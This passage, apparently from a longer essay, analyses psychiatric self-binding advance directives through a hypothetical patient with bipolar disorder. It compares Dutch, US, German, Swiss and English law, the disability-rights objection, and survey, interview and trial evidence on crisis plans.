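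This still would not give P the early admission he asked for, because he would remain free on Thursday. But if he had lost capacity by Sunday, the directive would apply even though he had torn it up.

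## What the law allows people to bind

Whether P could have any of these arrangements depends on where he lives. In most countries he can write that he wants early admission, but nobody has to act on it.

*An International Comparison of Psychiatric Advance Directive Policy* (Gloeckler, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) ranks eleven jurisdictions by the legal force their statutes give psychiatric advance directives. In the Australian state of Victoria, near the bottom, a directive only guides the treating psychiatrist. Germany ranks near the top because its directives bind clinicians to the patient's refusals. The Netherlands and Washington State also rank near the top, because their directives can bind patients to their own earlier requests.

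Before signing, P would want to know whether he may consent in advance to being compelled, whether he can revoke that consent during the crisis, who authorizes the override, and when clinicians may depart from what he wrote.

| | Advance consent to compulsion | Revocation in the crisis | Who authorizes the override | When clinicians may depart from the directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes | Only in writing and with capacity | A judge | They may override refusals once the patient meets the test for compulsory care |
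| Washington State | Yes, for up to 14 days in hospital | Only if the author kept that option | Two clinicians | Substandard, unavailable or unlawful treatment, and emergencies |
| Germany | Not on the author's own conditions | Yes, without formality | A court, on statutory grounds | Only if they have good reason to doubt that the directive is valid or applies |
| Switzerland | Yes, but it binds nobody | In writing or by destroying the document | A doctor or public authority, on statutory grounds | Whenever the patient is under involuntary commitment |
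| England and Wales | Only as a request | No set form, but needs capacity | Two doctors and a specialist social worker | Always for requests, and often for refusals during detention |

### The Dutch statute

The Netherlands added self-binding to its law on psychiatric admission in 2008. The Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act (Wvggz) replaced that law on 1 January 2020 and deals with self-binding directives in Articles 4:1 to 4:3.

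Under article 4:1, anyone aged sixteen or over who has capacity may draw up a directive with the clinician responsible for their care. It must state the circumstances that call for compulsory care, the care the person wants, how long that care may last, how long the directive stays valid, and whom to contact. Article 4:2 requires the clinician to sign it too. According to the *Factsheet zelfverbindingsverklaring*, which the Dutch mental health provider Fivoor wrote for its staff, the clinician asks a doctor to assess the patient's capacity and stops if the doctor finds it lacking. If the patient has capacity, the patient and clinician fill in a standard form and attach a care plan. Relatives or a patient advocate can help if the patient wants. The case goes to court only when the patient needs the care.

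The Dutch rule in Article 4:3 requires a person who wants to change or revoke the directive to do so in writing and to meet the same conditions as when making it. This gives P the protection he wants, because he could not cancel the directive by shouting at a nurse while manic on Sunday. But he also couldn't cancel it by phone in March, when he is well and has changed his mind. He would need another capacity assessment, and if he became manic while waiting for it, the old directive would still stand.

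Even with a valid directive, P's clinicians cannot simply admit him when his signs appear. They need a care authorization, the court order that permits compulsory care, and obtaining one takes several steps:

1. The clinicians report that the circumstances in the directive have arisen.
2. An independent psychiatrist examines P and writes a medical statement.
3. The hospital's medical director sends the papers to the public prosecutor.
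4. The prosecutor decides whether to petition the court.
5. A judge hears P, who has a lawyer, and grants or refuses the authorization.

Each step protects P from a mistake or from a decision made for the hospital's convenience, but together the steps can take more than four weeks. If he stopped sleeping on a Sunday in May, the judge might not rule until mid-June, when little in the flat would be left to save.

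It is also unclear what the judge must find. A psychiatrist whom van Melle and colleagues interviewed had helped a patient write a directive so that treatment could begin before the patient met the ordinary test for compulsory care. That test is "serious harm", which in the Dutch statute includes grave financial damage and social ruin as well as physical injury. On this psychiatrist's reading, the directive lowers the threshold. But according to the government's explanatory memorandum to a bill amending the act, *Memorie van toelichting Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*, the judge checks both the circumstances in the directive and the ordinary criteria, so the directive mainly settles in advance what the care will be. P would probably meet the Dutch test once strangers were robbing him, but not in a week when he had only talked fast and bought a train ticket.

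Dutch law is also vague about capacity. According to Gloeckler and colleagues, it implies that the patient must have lost capacity before the directive takes effect but does not explicitly require an assessment. It does require the patient to specify in the directive what will activate it. The woman whose directive allowed compulsory care if she showed any two of eight signs had this kind of directive.

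### Making the Dutch procedure faster

The memorandum acknowledges that the procedure fails the people it was meant for. The act does not fully explain how to apply for an authorization based on a directive, so clinicians apply for an ordinary one to be safe. When that application takes too long, they sometimes have to use a crisis measure, an emergency order for compulsory care, which is what the person who wrote the directive was trying to avoid.

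*Choosing to limit choice* (2012), an article on the 2008 provision, warned that too many detailed rules threaten the patient empowerment that self-binding is supposed to bring. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* similarly argues that the 2020 act's measures to enhance autonomy have also created more bureaucracy for patients. Few people use these measures. According to the memorandum, courts granted a care authorization in 15,239 cases in 2022, and in 856 of them patients had drawn up a plan of action, a related document for avoiding compulsion. Compulsory care itself is common. Inspectorate figures cited in Moinat's parliamentary questions, *De stijging van verplichte zorg in de ggz* (2026), show that 13,722 people received it in 2025, up from 13,022 the year before.

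In *Self-binding directives under the new Dutch Law on Compulsory Mental Health Care*, Scholten, van Melle and Widdershoven (2021) proposed that a judge should decide within 24 hours. The amending bill allows three working days from the petition. If P's case reached the court on a Friday morning, he would have a ruling by Saturday under the proposal and by Wednesday under the bill.

The bill fills the gap by letting clinicians start compulsory care before the judge rules. Once the petition is filed, they could give the forms of care that the petition lists from the directive, provided that serious harm threatens or has already begun. P might then get help on Friday afternoon. But if the judge found on Wednesday that the circumstances described in the directive had never arisen, P would have spent five days on a locked ward by mistake.

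The 24-hour proposal seems better because a judge would rule before force is used, or at least soon after. It would require judges and independent psychiatrists to be on duty at weekends, which is expensive for an instrument that hardly anyone uses, but few people will use it until it is faster. The deadline would also run only from the petition, so it wouldn't shorten the days or weeks spent preparing one. The Dutch judiciary (Rechtspraak) has given formal advice on the bill in *Wetgevingsadvies evaluatiewet Wvggz Wzd*, but the bill is still a proposal.

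### Washington and other American states

Chapter 71.32 of Washington's state code requires anyone who makes a mental health advance directive to state whether they can revoke it after losing capacity. If they give up that power, they accept that they may receive the treatment they chose even if they object at the time.

Suppose P had done this and consented to admission, but then refused to go in when he arrived at the hospital. A clinician would have to examine him and, with a second professional, find that he lacked capacity. The clinician would also have to record that he needed inpatient care and that nothing less restrictive would be enough. If P had named an agent to decide for him, the agent would have to agree. The hospital could then keep him for as long as he had specified, up to fourteen days. After that it would have to release him unless he agreed to stay or met the ordinary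 criteria for involuntary commitment.

All of this could happen in an afternoon without a judge's approval, although P could ask a court to order his release. The Dutch system is more likely to delay care that a patient asked for, possibly by weeks, while Washington's risks holding someone wrongly for several days before anyone outside the hospital reviews the decision. For a man who loses everything within a fortnight, Washington's version is probably more useful. Its fourteen-day limit also reduces the harm of a wrongful admission, but it is shorter than the four weeks P asked for, and his manias last for months.

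Gloeckler and colleagues note that people who write directives in Washington may set their own criteria for when the directive takes effect, and these need not include loss of capacity. Such a directive is still not capacity-insensitive for hospital admission, because a patient who has capacity and refuses can go home unless the ordinary commitment law applies. P could not use the statute to have himself admitted in the warm week in May.

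Washington's statute binds P more firmly than it binds the hospital. Clinicians may decline an instruction if following it would break the law or fall below the accepted standard of care, if the treatment is unavailable, or if, in an emergency, following it would endanger someone's life or health.

Minnesota and Oregon adopted simpler laws in the early 1990s. Minnesota lets a competent adult accept or refuse "intrusive" treatment in advance, meaning electroconvulsive therapy or antipsychotic medication. The adult can revoke the declaration only while competent. Oregon's declaration is likewise irrevocable while its author is incapable, but it can also cover a hospital stay of up to seventeen days. Stephenson and colleagues treat such irrevocability as one element of self-binding. It is not enough on its own, because P can stay in his flat if nobody has the power to take him to hospital.

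Virginia lets people consent in advance to treatment over their later objection if a health care provider certifies that they understand what this means. The same law covers medical and psychiatric directives, so the option is open to people who fear dementia as well as people with bipolar disorder.

Federal law helps mainly by making hospitals inform patients. *A Typology of Advance Statements in Mental Health Care* describes the Patient Self-Determination Act of 1991, which requires hospitals that receive federal funds to tell patients at admission about their right to make an advance directive and to ask whether they have one. But a patient who first learns of this right at admission is in a poor position to use it.

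### Hargrave v. Vermont

Nancy Hargrave, who had paranoid schizophrenia and had been in Vermont's state hospital several times, signed a durable power of attorney for health care in 1999. People use this document to name someone to make health care decisions for them if they lose capacity, and they can include instructions. In hers, Hargrave refused antipsychotic medication and electroconvulsive therapy.

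Vermont's Act 114 let the state override refusals like hers. If a committed patient had refused medication in a durable power of attorney, the court had to respect the refusal for 45 days. If the patient had not improved significantly by then and still lacked capacity, the court could authorize the medication.

Hargrave sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which forbids public bodies to discriminate because of disability. In *Hargrave v. Vermont* (2003), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit ruled in her favor. Vermont let anyone create a durable power of attorney, but it had created this way of overriding one only for people it had committed for mental illness. Someone who refused chemotherapy in advance faced no such procedure, even if the refusal would kill them. Vermont argued that committed patients were dangerous. The court answered that the act's exception for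 dangerous people concerns threats to others, whereas Vermont also committed people who were a danger only to themselves.

If Hargrave had requested the same drugs, the state would not have needed a special procedure, because her doctors would have had her written consent and would probably have welcomed it. The case shows that a state can be much more willing to accept a directive that matches its doctors' recommendations than one that doesn't.

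Dutch law has a similar imbalance. Patients can bind themselves to accept treatment, but Gloeckler and colleagues report that clinicians may override an advance refusal once the patient meets the criteria for compulsory care. This difference is hard to defend by appeal to precedent autonomy. If P's decision in the spring to request a drug has authority, Hargrave's decision to refuse one had the same authority. Enforcing P's directive takes force, unlike respecting Hargrave's, but that is a reason to add safeguards for requests rather than to weaken refusals.

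*Hargrave* binds only the courts of the Second Circuit, which covers Vermont, New York and Connecticut, and it doesn't oblige any state to enforce a request for early detention. Its reasoning may even count against some self-binding statutes, because a statute that lets only psychiatric patients sign away their later objections also singles out one group, although it does so by giving them an extra option. Virginia's law is easier to defend on this point because anyone can use it.

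### Germany and Switzerland

Hargrave would not have needed to sue in Germany, where the law has treated physical and mental illness alike since it first regulated advance directives in 2009. A valid refusal binds clinicians even when the patient is involuntarily committed. They may set it aside only if they have good grounds to doubt that it is valid or that it covers the situation. The patient can revoke it without any formality. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense because a person who revokes a refusal is usually accepting care.

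P would do less well under German law. He can prevent treatment by refusing it in advance. He can also consent in advance, but his clinicians may not use force merely because he has written down when they should. Any treatment against his current wishes must meet the criteria in the German Civil Code.

Under German law, a directive cannot prevent the commitment of someone who is a danger to others, but it can rule out the drug that would make that person safe to release. The hospital must then hold a patient whom it may not treat, possibly for a long time. Gloeckler and colleagues say that clinicians still lack guidance for this situation. The refusal should probably stand, since detention on a locked ward protects other people without the drug. But anyone drafting such a refusal should know beforehand that it could lead to a long detention without treatment.

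In Switzerland, the force of an advance directive depends on the patient's legal status. A patient's refusal binds doctors in a general hospital, and in a psychiatric hospital if she is there voluntarily. Once she is committed involuntarily, doctors need only take her psychiatric instructions "into account", although her refusal of other treatment, such as a blood transfusion, still binds them. Gloeckler and colleagues point out that commitment doesn't require a lack of capacity. Her psychiatric instructions therefore stop being binding in the crisis she wrote them for, possibly while she can still decide for herself. Switzerland recorded at least 18,367 involuntary commitments in 2022, one of the highest rates in Europe.

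If P were in Switzerland, he could use his directive to tell the clinicians what worked last time and say that he agrees to compulsion. They may well follow it, but only because they agree with it.

### England and Wales after the 2025 Act

P lives under English law, which has never had a statute on self-binding. At present he can write an advance statement asking for an assessment under the Mental Health Act 1983 when his signs appear. The statement can inform that assessment, but two doctors, usually psychiatrists, and a specialist social worker must still agree that he meets the criteria for detention.

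Advance refusals are stronger in England, where the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes a valid one binding in ordinary medicine. But doctors may still give most psychiatric medication to a detained patient who refused it in advance, which is the situation where P's refusal would matter most. They may not give electroconvulsive therapy over such a refusal except in an emergency.

When Gloeckler and colleagues' comparison appeared in May 2025, Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Advance choices across jurisdictions* noted that the Mental Health Bill was about to enter its committee stage in the House of Commons. The bill became the Mental Health Act 2025 that October. The act gives statutory recognition to the advance choice document, in which a person with capacity records wishes, feelings and decisions, including refusals, for a time when they may lack capacity and need psychiatric care. Health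 bodies must make information about these documents available and arrange help for people who want to write one.

Clinicians must consider the patient's past and present wishes when they decide on treatment, and these would include P's list of signs and medicines, but a request in an advance choice document does not bind them. A valid refusal gets more protection than before. Clinicians will generally need a compelling reason and the agreement of an independent doctor to give a detained patient a drug that she has validly refused in advance. This protection is weaker than under the German rule but stronger than under the Swiss one.

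The act does not let P bind himself. It may make early admission harder, because it raises the threshold for detention to a risk of serious harm. The reform was meant to reduce unnecessary detention, which is a reasonable aim given how many people object to being detained. But clinicians who already think P falls short of the old threshold will have to apply a higher one, even though he has asked them in writing to act sooner.

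Most of the 2025 act takes effect only when ministers bring it into force by regulations. The government planned to write a new code of practice and train staff before starting the first major phase in 2027. It expected full implementation to take about ten years. On that timetable, the new rules on advance choice documents and treatment refusals do not yet apply in late 2026. P can write such a document now, and some services will help him, but it has only the weight the older law gives it.

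### The disability-rights objection

All of these systems rely on findings of incapacity, involuntary treatment, or both. The committee that oversees the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has said that states should abandon both practices.

Article 12 of the convention recognizes that people with disabilities "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to make decisions that the law recognizes. Mental capacity is the skill that P's assessors try to measure. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee argued that states may not take away people's legal capacity because they find their mental capacity lacking. In practice, people with a diagnosis are the ones who have to pass a test of how well they understand and weigh information, even though the test may look neutral. For example,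 two psychiatrists will not assess a man who spends his savings on a boat unless he has a history like P's.

The committee wants supported decision-making instead, in which people get the help they need to make and express their own decisions. If nobody can find out what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not on their own view of what would be good for that person. The committee also holds that forced psychiatric treatment violates the convention.

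The committee nevertheless favors advance planning. According to its General Comment, the person who writes a directive should decide when it takes effect, and this should not depend on a finding of mental incapacity. That rule alone would suit P well, since he could name three warning signs and skip the capacity assessment. But the committee also rejects forced treatment, so if he refused in May, or on the Sunday, his clinicians would have to leave.

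In *Psychiatric advance directives under the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues (2019) argue that the committee's interpretation makes directives ineffective in the situations where they would be most useful. They argue that under a more flexible reading of the convention, supporters could carry out the directive as the person's will. But somebody would then have to decide that P's words on Sunday do not express his will, and the supporters might not be accountable to anyone for that decision. Scholten and colleagues would therefore combine supported decision-making with an assessment of competence.

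The reply is a sound objection to the committee's abolition of capacity tests. An interpreter who follows the directive over what its author now says has judged that the later statement deserves less weight, and will probably point to false beliefs or a failure to grasp what happened last time. That is close to an assessment of capacity, but without the second opinion, the written criteria or the right of appeal. It seems safer for P if whoever makes this judgment has to call it an assessment of capacity and defend it to a judge.

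The reply answers the complaint about discrimination less well. That complaint is strongest against laws, such as Switzerland's, that allow people with a psychiatric diagnosis to be detained as dangerous whether or not they have capacity, because people without a diagnosis may not be detained for taking serious risks with their own lives. The complaint is much weaker against a directive that overrides P only when he cannot decide, since others may also decide for unconscious and delirious patients. Such a directive still treats P differently if his assessors expect more of him than they would of a heart patient who refuses surgery. The remedy would be to apply one standard of capacity throughout medicine and to let any adult use a self-binding directive, as Virginia nearly does.

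The legal status of the committee's view is disputed. General comments carry authority, but they do not bind the convention's member states. When the Netherlands ratified the convention in 2016, it declared that it understood the treaty to allow compulsory care as a last resort, with legal safeguards. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it. Gloeckler and colleagues read the treaty's plain words as requiring respect for a person's "rights, will, and preferences", but not as rejecting mental capacity as a valid concept. The wording allows this reading, but it lists will and preferences side by side without specifying which should prevail when P's will in the spring conflicts with his preference on Sunday.

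## What patients say and what trials have found

The UN committee speaks for people with disabilities when it rejects forced treatment, but many people with illnesses like P's who have given an opinion disagree with it. Most of the evidence comes from an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in October 2017. *Why have I not been told about this?* (Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019) analyzed the multiple-choice answers, and Gergel and colleagues analyzed the free-text answers.

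### The Bipolar UK survey

The survey's one multiple-choice question about self-binding was whether it is a good idea for a person to make a statement asking others to respect their advance care plan even if the person disagrees with it during an episode of illness. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 356 answered "definitely yes" and 363 "probably yes". Another 120 were neutral, 90 said "probably no" or "definitely no", and three did not answer.

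When the next question asked why, 621 people wrote a reply. Gergel and colleagues set aside 56 of these, mostly because they could not tell whether the writer had understood the idea. That left 565 replies: 463 from people who endorsed self-binding, 37 from people who were ambivalent and 65 from people who rejected it.

Of the 463 endorsers, 411 gave as a reason that illness distorts their thinking. Only 58 mentioned practical benefits such as faster treatment or a lower risk of suicide, and 36 mentioned gains in control, authenticity or rights. One person who already gives staff permission to detain them wrote, "It gives back the power to me." The endorsers' emphasis on thinking contrasts with the mental health laws they live under, which use disorder and risk as criteria rather than capacity.

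Half of those who rejected self-binding raised practical problems. Twenty-six said that their views when ill are still valid, and the same number said that overriding those views would violate their rights or dignity. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another respondent enjoys mania, gets a lot done while manic and does far more damage when depressed. This person would not want treatment for mania, but expected any psychiatrist to press for it and did not expect to win the argument. Nearly all the ambivalent respondents had practical worries, such as a plan going out of date.

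Only twelve respondents worried about whether clinicians could be sure a patient had lost capacity before they acted. Gergel and colleagues take this as a sign that patients expect a severe episode to bring a clear loss of capacity, and think it weakens the fear of premature overrides. That seems too hopeful, because respondents were asked about "an episode of illness" and not specifically about its first days, when capacity is hardest to judge. One ambivalent respondent had sometimes been "unwell but still perfectly able to make my own decisions".

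### Three percentages from one survey

Later papers give different figures for support in this survey. Of all 932 respondents, 77% called a self-binding statement a good idea. The figure rises to 82% among the 565 who gave usable explanations, largely because only 31% of neutral respondents gave one, compared with 64% of those who endorsed the idea and 72% of those who rejected it.

The third figure, 69%, combines two questions. It counts the 641 people who endorsed self-binding and also wanted to write a plan with a psychiatrist or family doctor, who would sign it. Hindley and colleagues built this measure as a stand-in for interest in self-binding directives, since Gergel and Owen's model needs a clinician's cooperation. Van Melle and colleagues cite the 69% as the share in favor of a self-binding clause, but the figure for that question alone is 77%. (Hindley and colleagues also print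 the "probably yes" answers as 36% of the sample, although 363 of 932 is 39%.)

None of these figures measures support for forced treatment. The question did not mention detention or force, and the plan it described could equally have consisted of refusals. Hindley and colleagues thought that explaining self-binding directives in a survey would cause confusion, and they warn that the results do not directly endorse such directives. Some respondents evidently had refusals in mind. One rejected the idea because a person who had asked to be treated at home might turn out to be dangerous and need a hospital, an objection that applies to directives like Hargrave's but not to those like P's. A fifth of the sample thought people should be able to use a plan to refuse all medication, and this group was about as interested in self-binding as everyone else.

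In a separate question about what a plan should contain, 68% chose a request for hospital admission. This comes closer to what P wants, but a person can request admission without agreeing that anyone may hold them in hospital.

The sample is also narrow. Bipolar UK emailed 20,134 people, and 1,131 (5.6%) completed the survey or a parallel one for carers. People already interested in planning ahead were presumably more likely to reply. Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 71% were women, 87% were white British and 64% had been to university, whereas about half of British people with the illness are women and 36% have a university education. Respondents reported their own diagnoses.

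So the survey can't be used to estimate what proportion of patients would sign a self-binding directive. But it shows that several hundred people like the idea, which is a good part of what a legislature needs to know, because a voluntary document doesn't need majority support the way a policy applied to every patient would.

Trust in mental health professionals was the clearest predictor of interest. People who lacked it had less than half the odds of being interested in self-binding with a doctor's involvement. Part of this gap comes from the measure, which counted anyone unwilling to work with a doctor as uninterested. But the gap is also consistent with the concern that patients could be pressured during drafting, because those who most distrust their psychiatrists would have to write the document with one.

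### Looking back on detention

Among the people who explained their answers, those who had been detained under the Mental Health Act were slightly more likely to endorse self-binding than the rest, which is the opposite of what we would expect if detention usually turned people against coercion. Of the 193 who had been detained, a third of the group, 165 (85%) endorsed self-binding, compared with 80% of the others. Hindley and colleagues found a similar pattern in the full sample, but it was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons they made. The survey may also have missed the people most embittered by detention, who could have left the mailing list or ignored the email.

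Gergel and colleagues cite three studies in which other researchers asked patients directly whether their involuntary treatment was right. Priebe and colleagues asked patients in eleven European countries one month and three months after admission. Owen and colleagues asked inpatients who were regaining capacity, and Katsakou and colleagues interviewed patients about why they thought their hospitalization had been right or wrong. Gergel and colleagues say this small literature shows that a substantial proportion of patients thought the treatment justified, which still allows that a large number did not.

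Studies of this kind fail to reach some patients at follow-up, and their missing answers can greatly affect the result. Suppose researchers recruit 100 detained patients and interview 70 of them three months later, and 45 approve of what happened. Approval among those interviewed is 64%. If all 30 missing patients disapprove, the true figure is 45%, and if they all approve, it is 75%. Patients who are angry with the hospital have a reason not to return its calls, so the true figure is more likely to be in the lower half of that range.

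Even with perfect follow-up, P could not learn much from these studies. Most of the patients were detained under ordinary law, which tends to be applied late, and few can have asked in advance to be detained. A woman who is glad that the police found her on a bridge may not have wanted to be on a locked ward three weeks earlier. Disapproval is also ambiguous. P might well tell an interviewer that his last admission was wrong, meaning that it came too late, and a researcher could easily count him as an opponent of coercion.

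Having asked for the treatment might change how it feels afterward. In the German study by Potthoff and colleagues, a patient who had no directive imagined having one and was sure that it would: "I wanted it. I wanted to be tied up, so to speak." The Dutch woman whose sister had raised the alarm had a directive, and she told van Melle and colleagues that presenting her own plan made her feel "less small" than having to say that an institution had imposed a measure on her.

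### Interviews with people who have used directives

That Dutch study is the best source on how enforceable directives work in practice. Between February 2020 and October 2021, van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven patients who had a self-binding directive, thirteen professionals who had worked with one, and an expert on the policy. Some patients had only recently made their directives, while one had had a directive for thirteen years. Few of the professionals had experience with many cases, and several had helped write just one directive.

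Most of the patients and professionals said the main benefit was having more say over care. One patient explained that she never becomes dangerous enough for ordinary admission, so without the directive nobody could admit her in time. Another had used his to rule out a particular institution, because he knew too many people there. A psychologist described a woman who had asked for medication as soon as possible, because her earlier episodes had shown that delay could double both her hospital stay and her recovery time.

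Some directives seem to have worked without force. The policy expert said that just having one had given some people enough peace of mind to continue outpatient treatment. Staff can also show the document to someone who is starting to refuse, and the person may then agree to come in. If directives often work this way, they may reduce compulsion even though they authorize it, but nobody in the study could say how often they do.

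In the same interviews, people described several failures. One woman's directive asked for medication immediately on admission, but the ward did not learn of it until her outpatient team arrived a week later. A nurse practitioner expected an authorization within three days for a patient whose case everyone, including the court, agreed was urgent, but it did not come in time. A psychiatrist said that some patients go "from zero to one hundred" so quickly that staff have to use an emergency order anyway. Another doubted the value of directives altogether, because the preferred drug may be out of stock or the psychosis may look different this time, leaving the patient with what the psychiatrist called a sham wish list.

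These accounts show what can go wrong and are more informative than opinions about a hypothetical directive, but they can't show how often it goes wrong, since nobody counted how often a directive should have taken effect. The patients were also a favorable group. They received the invitation through professionals with experience of directives, all seven had chosen to make one, and three worked for mental health institutions as peer experts. Patients who had torn up a directive or refused to write one did not take part.

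Van Melle and colleagues noticed that their participants rarely raised the fundamental objections found in the philosophical literature, such as the impossibility of changing one's mind, and they suggest that these objections do not apply in practice. But people who hold such an objection are unlikely to sign a self-binding directive, so a study of signatories will rarely include them. The British survey did include them, in the 26 people who thought that overriding their refusal would violate their rights or dignity.

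Potthoff and colleagues spoke to 22 people in Germany, where no one can make an enforceable directive of this kind. Six were patients, six relatives, five professionals and five researchers in ethics and law. They too mostly thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Patients and relatives tended to see early admission as help, even when it was involuntary, but were more critical of early forced medication, a distinction the other studies do not highlight. Some participants hoped that a calm ward at the start of an episode would make forced medication unnecessary. A template for directives could easily reflect this distinction by asking for consent to admission and to forced medication in separate boxes.

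Scholten and colleagues compared the German, Dutch and British findings and found that they agreed on most points and differed mainly because of local circumstances. German professionals worried more that a detailed directive would limit what they could do, probably because German law does not let them override one for the patient's own good. Dutch and British participants worried more about whether a bed would be available. In 2021, Germany had 1.30 psychiatric beds per 1,000 inhabitants, the Netherlands had 0.79 and the United Kingdom had 0.34. A directive that provides for P's early admission is less useful where wards are full, and if he does get a bed, he may be taking it from someone who is sicker.

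The comparison also reports that participants had few or no worries about an increase in coercion. This is hard to reconcile with the German study, in which every group of patients, relatives and professionals feared that a lower threshold for intervention could lead to more coercion through misuse. The research teams that produced the three sets of findings compared them through discussion among themselves, so the comparison is better read as their own summary than as an independent check.

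### Trials of crisis plans and ordinary directives

Researchers have run several randomized trials of crisis plans and ordinary psychiatric advance directives to test how these documents affect the people who sign them, which interviews and surveys can't establish. The trials randomly assign patients either to make a plan or to continue their usual care.

The early results were encouraging. *Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry*, by Henderson, Flood and colleagues, reports a trial of 160 people in southern England who had a psychotic illness or bipolar disorder and a recent hospital admission. *Randomised Controlled Trial of Joint Crisis Plans to Reduce Compulsory Treatment*, by Barrett, Waheed and colleagues (2013), gives the results: over fifteen months, clinicians used the Mental Health Act on 13% of people with a joint crisis plan and 27% of the control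 group. People with plans also spent an average of 14 days under compulsion, compared with 31 for the control group.

A much larger trial did not reproduce this result. In *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment*, Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues (2013) assigned 569 patients from 64 English community teams and followed them for eighteen months. Clinicians detained 49 people (18%) in the group offered plans and 56 (20%) in the control group. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of about two-fifths in the odds of detention to an increase of about the same size, so the trial rules out a very large benefit but not a moderate one. Patients who made plans did report slightly better relationships with their clinicians.

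Several features of the trial may have hidden an effect. Some teams folded the planning meeting into a routine review and took little notice of what the patient wanted. The control group's standard care already included a written crisis plan. *Advance decision-making in mental health*, a paper on reforming English law, attributes the difference between the two trials' results to clinicians' commitment. It describes the facilitator in the smaller trial as a senior nurse whom most of the teams knew, while the facilitators in the larger one were strangers to them. That is plausible, but the smaller trial's result may also have been due to chance, since the difference amounted to about eleven people and small trials often produce results that larger ones do not confirm.

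*Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits* (Ruchlewska, Wierdsma and colleagues, 2014) compared two ways of writing a plan in Rotterdam. The trial assigned 69 outpatients to make a plan with a patient advocate, 70 to make one with their clinician, and 73 to usual care. Over eighteen months, courts ordered the admission of 16% of the advocate group, 10% of the clinician group and 26% of the usual-care group. The plans had no significant effect on emergency detentions, overall admissions or emergency visits. The difference in court-ordered admissions may be due to chance, since it was the one significant result among several outcomes and rests on 37 admitted patients. Clinicians needed an average of five reminders to finish a plan, while advocates needed none.

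The French trial of peer workers has the strongest positive result of the larger studies. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, by Tinland and colleagues, reports that 53 of the 196 people offered a peer worker's help had a compulsory admission within a year, compared with 79 of the 198 in the control group.

| Trial | Participants | Follow-up | Compulsory admission with a plan | Compulsory admission in the control group |
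|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | 160 | 15 months | 13% | 27% |
| Thornicroft and colleagues | 569 | 18 months | 18% | 20% |
| Ruchlewska and colleagues, court-ordered only | 212 | 18 months | 16% with an advocate, 10% with a clinician | 26% |
| Tinland and colleagues | 394 | 12 months | 27% | 40% |

The French figures came from administrative records, so they cover everyone in the trial, including the third or so who missed the final interview. But the treating clinicians knew which group each patient was in, which could have influenced a borderline decision to detain.

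It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the directives. Only 107 of the 196 people offered help completed one, and only 29 are known to have used it in a crisis. The groups differed by 26 people with a compulsory admission, so the documents alone could explain the gap only if nearly every one of those uses prevented an admission. Some further uses may have gone unrecorded because of missed interviews, but the conversations with a peer worker probably accounted for some of the effect, whether or not anyone later used the directive.

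About the same number of people were admitted to the hospital in both groups, 70 with peer workers' help and 79 without. All 79 in the control group had at least one compulsory admission, while 17 of the 70 in the peer-worker group had only voluntary ones. Tinland and colleagues think directives may make people more willing to go to the hospital in a crisis, and the figures fit that explanation.

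### What pooling the trials adds

Reviewers have pooled these trials with a few others to get a more precise estimate. *Interventions to reduce compulsory psychiatric admissions* (De Jong, Kamperman and colleagues, 2016) found that advance statements, which include crisis plans, were associated with fewer compulsory admissions, while community treatment orders and programs to improve medication compliance were not. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* reports that reduction as 23%, and a 2019 analysis of five trials, which Tinland and colleagues cite, puts it at 25%.

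These are relative reductions. If 20 in every 100 patients would otherwise be detained, as in the larger English trial, a reduction of a quarter would prevent five detentions. At the French rate of 40 in 100, it would prevent ten. The two estimates are also less independent than they appear, because so few trials exist that the reviews must share most of them. De Jong and colleagues found only thirteen randomized trials of any intervention that had measured compulsory admission.

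Broader reviews are less favorable. *Zero Tolerance for Coercion?* reports only a weak association between shared decision-making, which includes crisis plans, and fewer compulsory admissions across six trials. *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare* lists nine controlled studies that found no significant effect of facilitated planning on hospital admissions overall and two that found a benefit. Together with the French result, this suggests that planning changes how some people are admitted more than whether they are admitted.

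### Why these trials do not test self-binding

None of the documents in the four trials authorized anyone to override a later refusal. The Dutch plans were not legally binding, and the English and French ones recorded preferences. The trials give P reason to think that planning for a crisis with a helper may well be worthwhile, but they did not test the override clause he most wants to add.

Every trial also treated compulsory admission as a bad outcome, but P wants his directive to produce one, early in the episode. Suppose researchers followed 100 people like him for several years. Without self-binding, clinicians detain 40 of them late in an episode, for an average of 60 days each, and 25 people lose their home or savings. With self-binding, clinicians detain 50 early, for an average of 20 days each, and five people suffer such losses. The total time under compulsion falls from 2,400 days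 to 1,000. By the trials' measure, the directives would still have failed, because compulsory admissions rose by a quarter.

A trial could also report that self-binding was harmless without having tested it, because compulsory admissions might not rise if clinicians ignored the directives. Gergel and colleagues therefore argue that avoiding involuntary treatment cannot be the only test of advance planning in mental health.

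In most of these studies, only a minority of participants also had P's illness. About three-quarters of the participants in the larger English trial had schizophrenia or a related disorder, and only 35% of those in the French trial had bipolar I disorder. Someone with a long-term psychotic illness may not recover as fully between episodes as P does, and so may have less to gain from a document that relies on recovery.

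When Gergel and colleagues published the survey, members of the team were running an implementation study of self-binding directives for people with bipolar disorder in Britain. The researchers recruit from clinical services and try to include people who have been treated compulsorily, which should correct some of the bias from surveying a charity's mailing list. But English law doesn't make the requests in these directives binding, so the study can show whether patients and staff are able to write and use them, but not what happens when a hospital has to obey one.

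*A crisis planning and monitoring intervention to reduce compulsory hospital readmissions* (Johnson, Birken and colleagues, 2024) is the protocol for a randomized feasibility study of crisis planning after a compulsory admission. A feasibility study tests whether researchers can recruit and keep enough patients for a full trial. According to the paper's title, the intervention is meant to reduce compulsory readmissions, so even a full trial on the same lines would not answer P's question.

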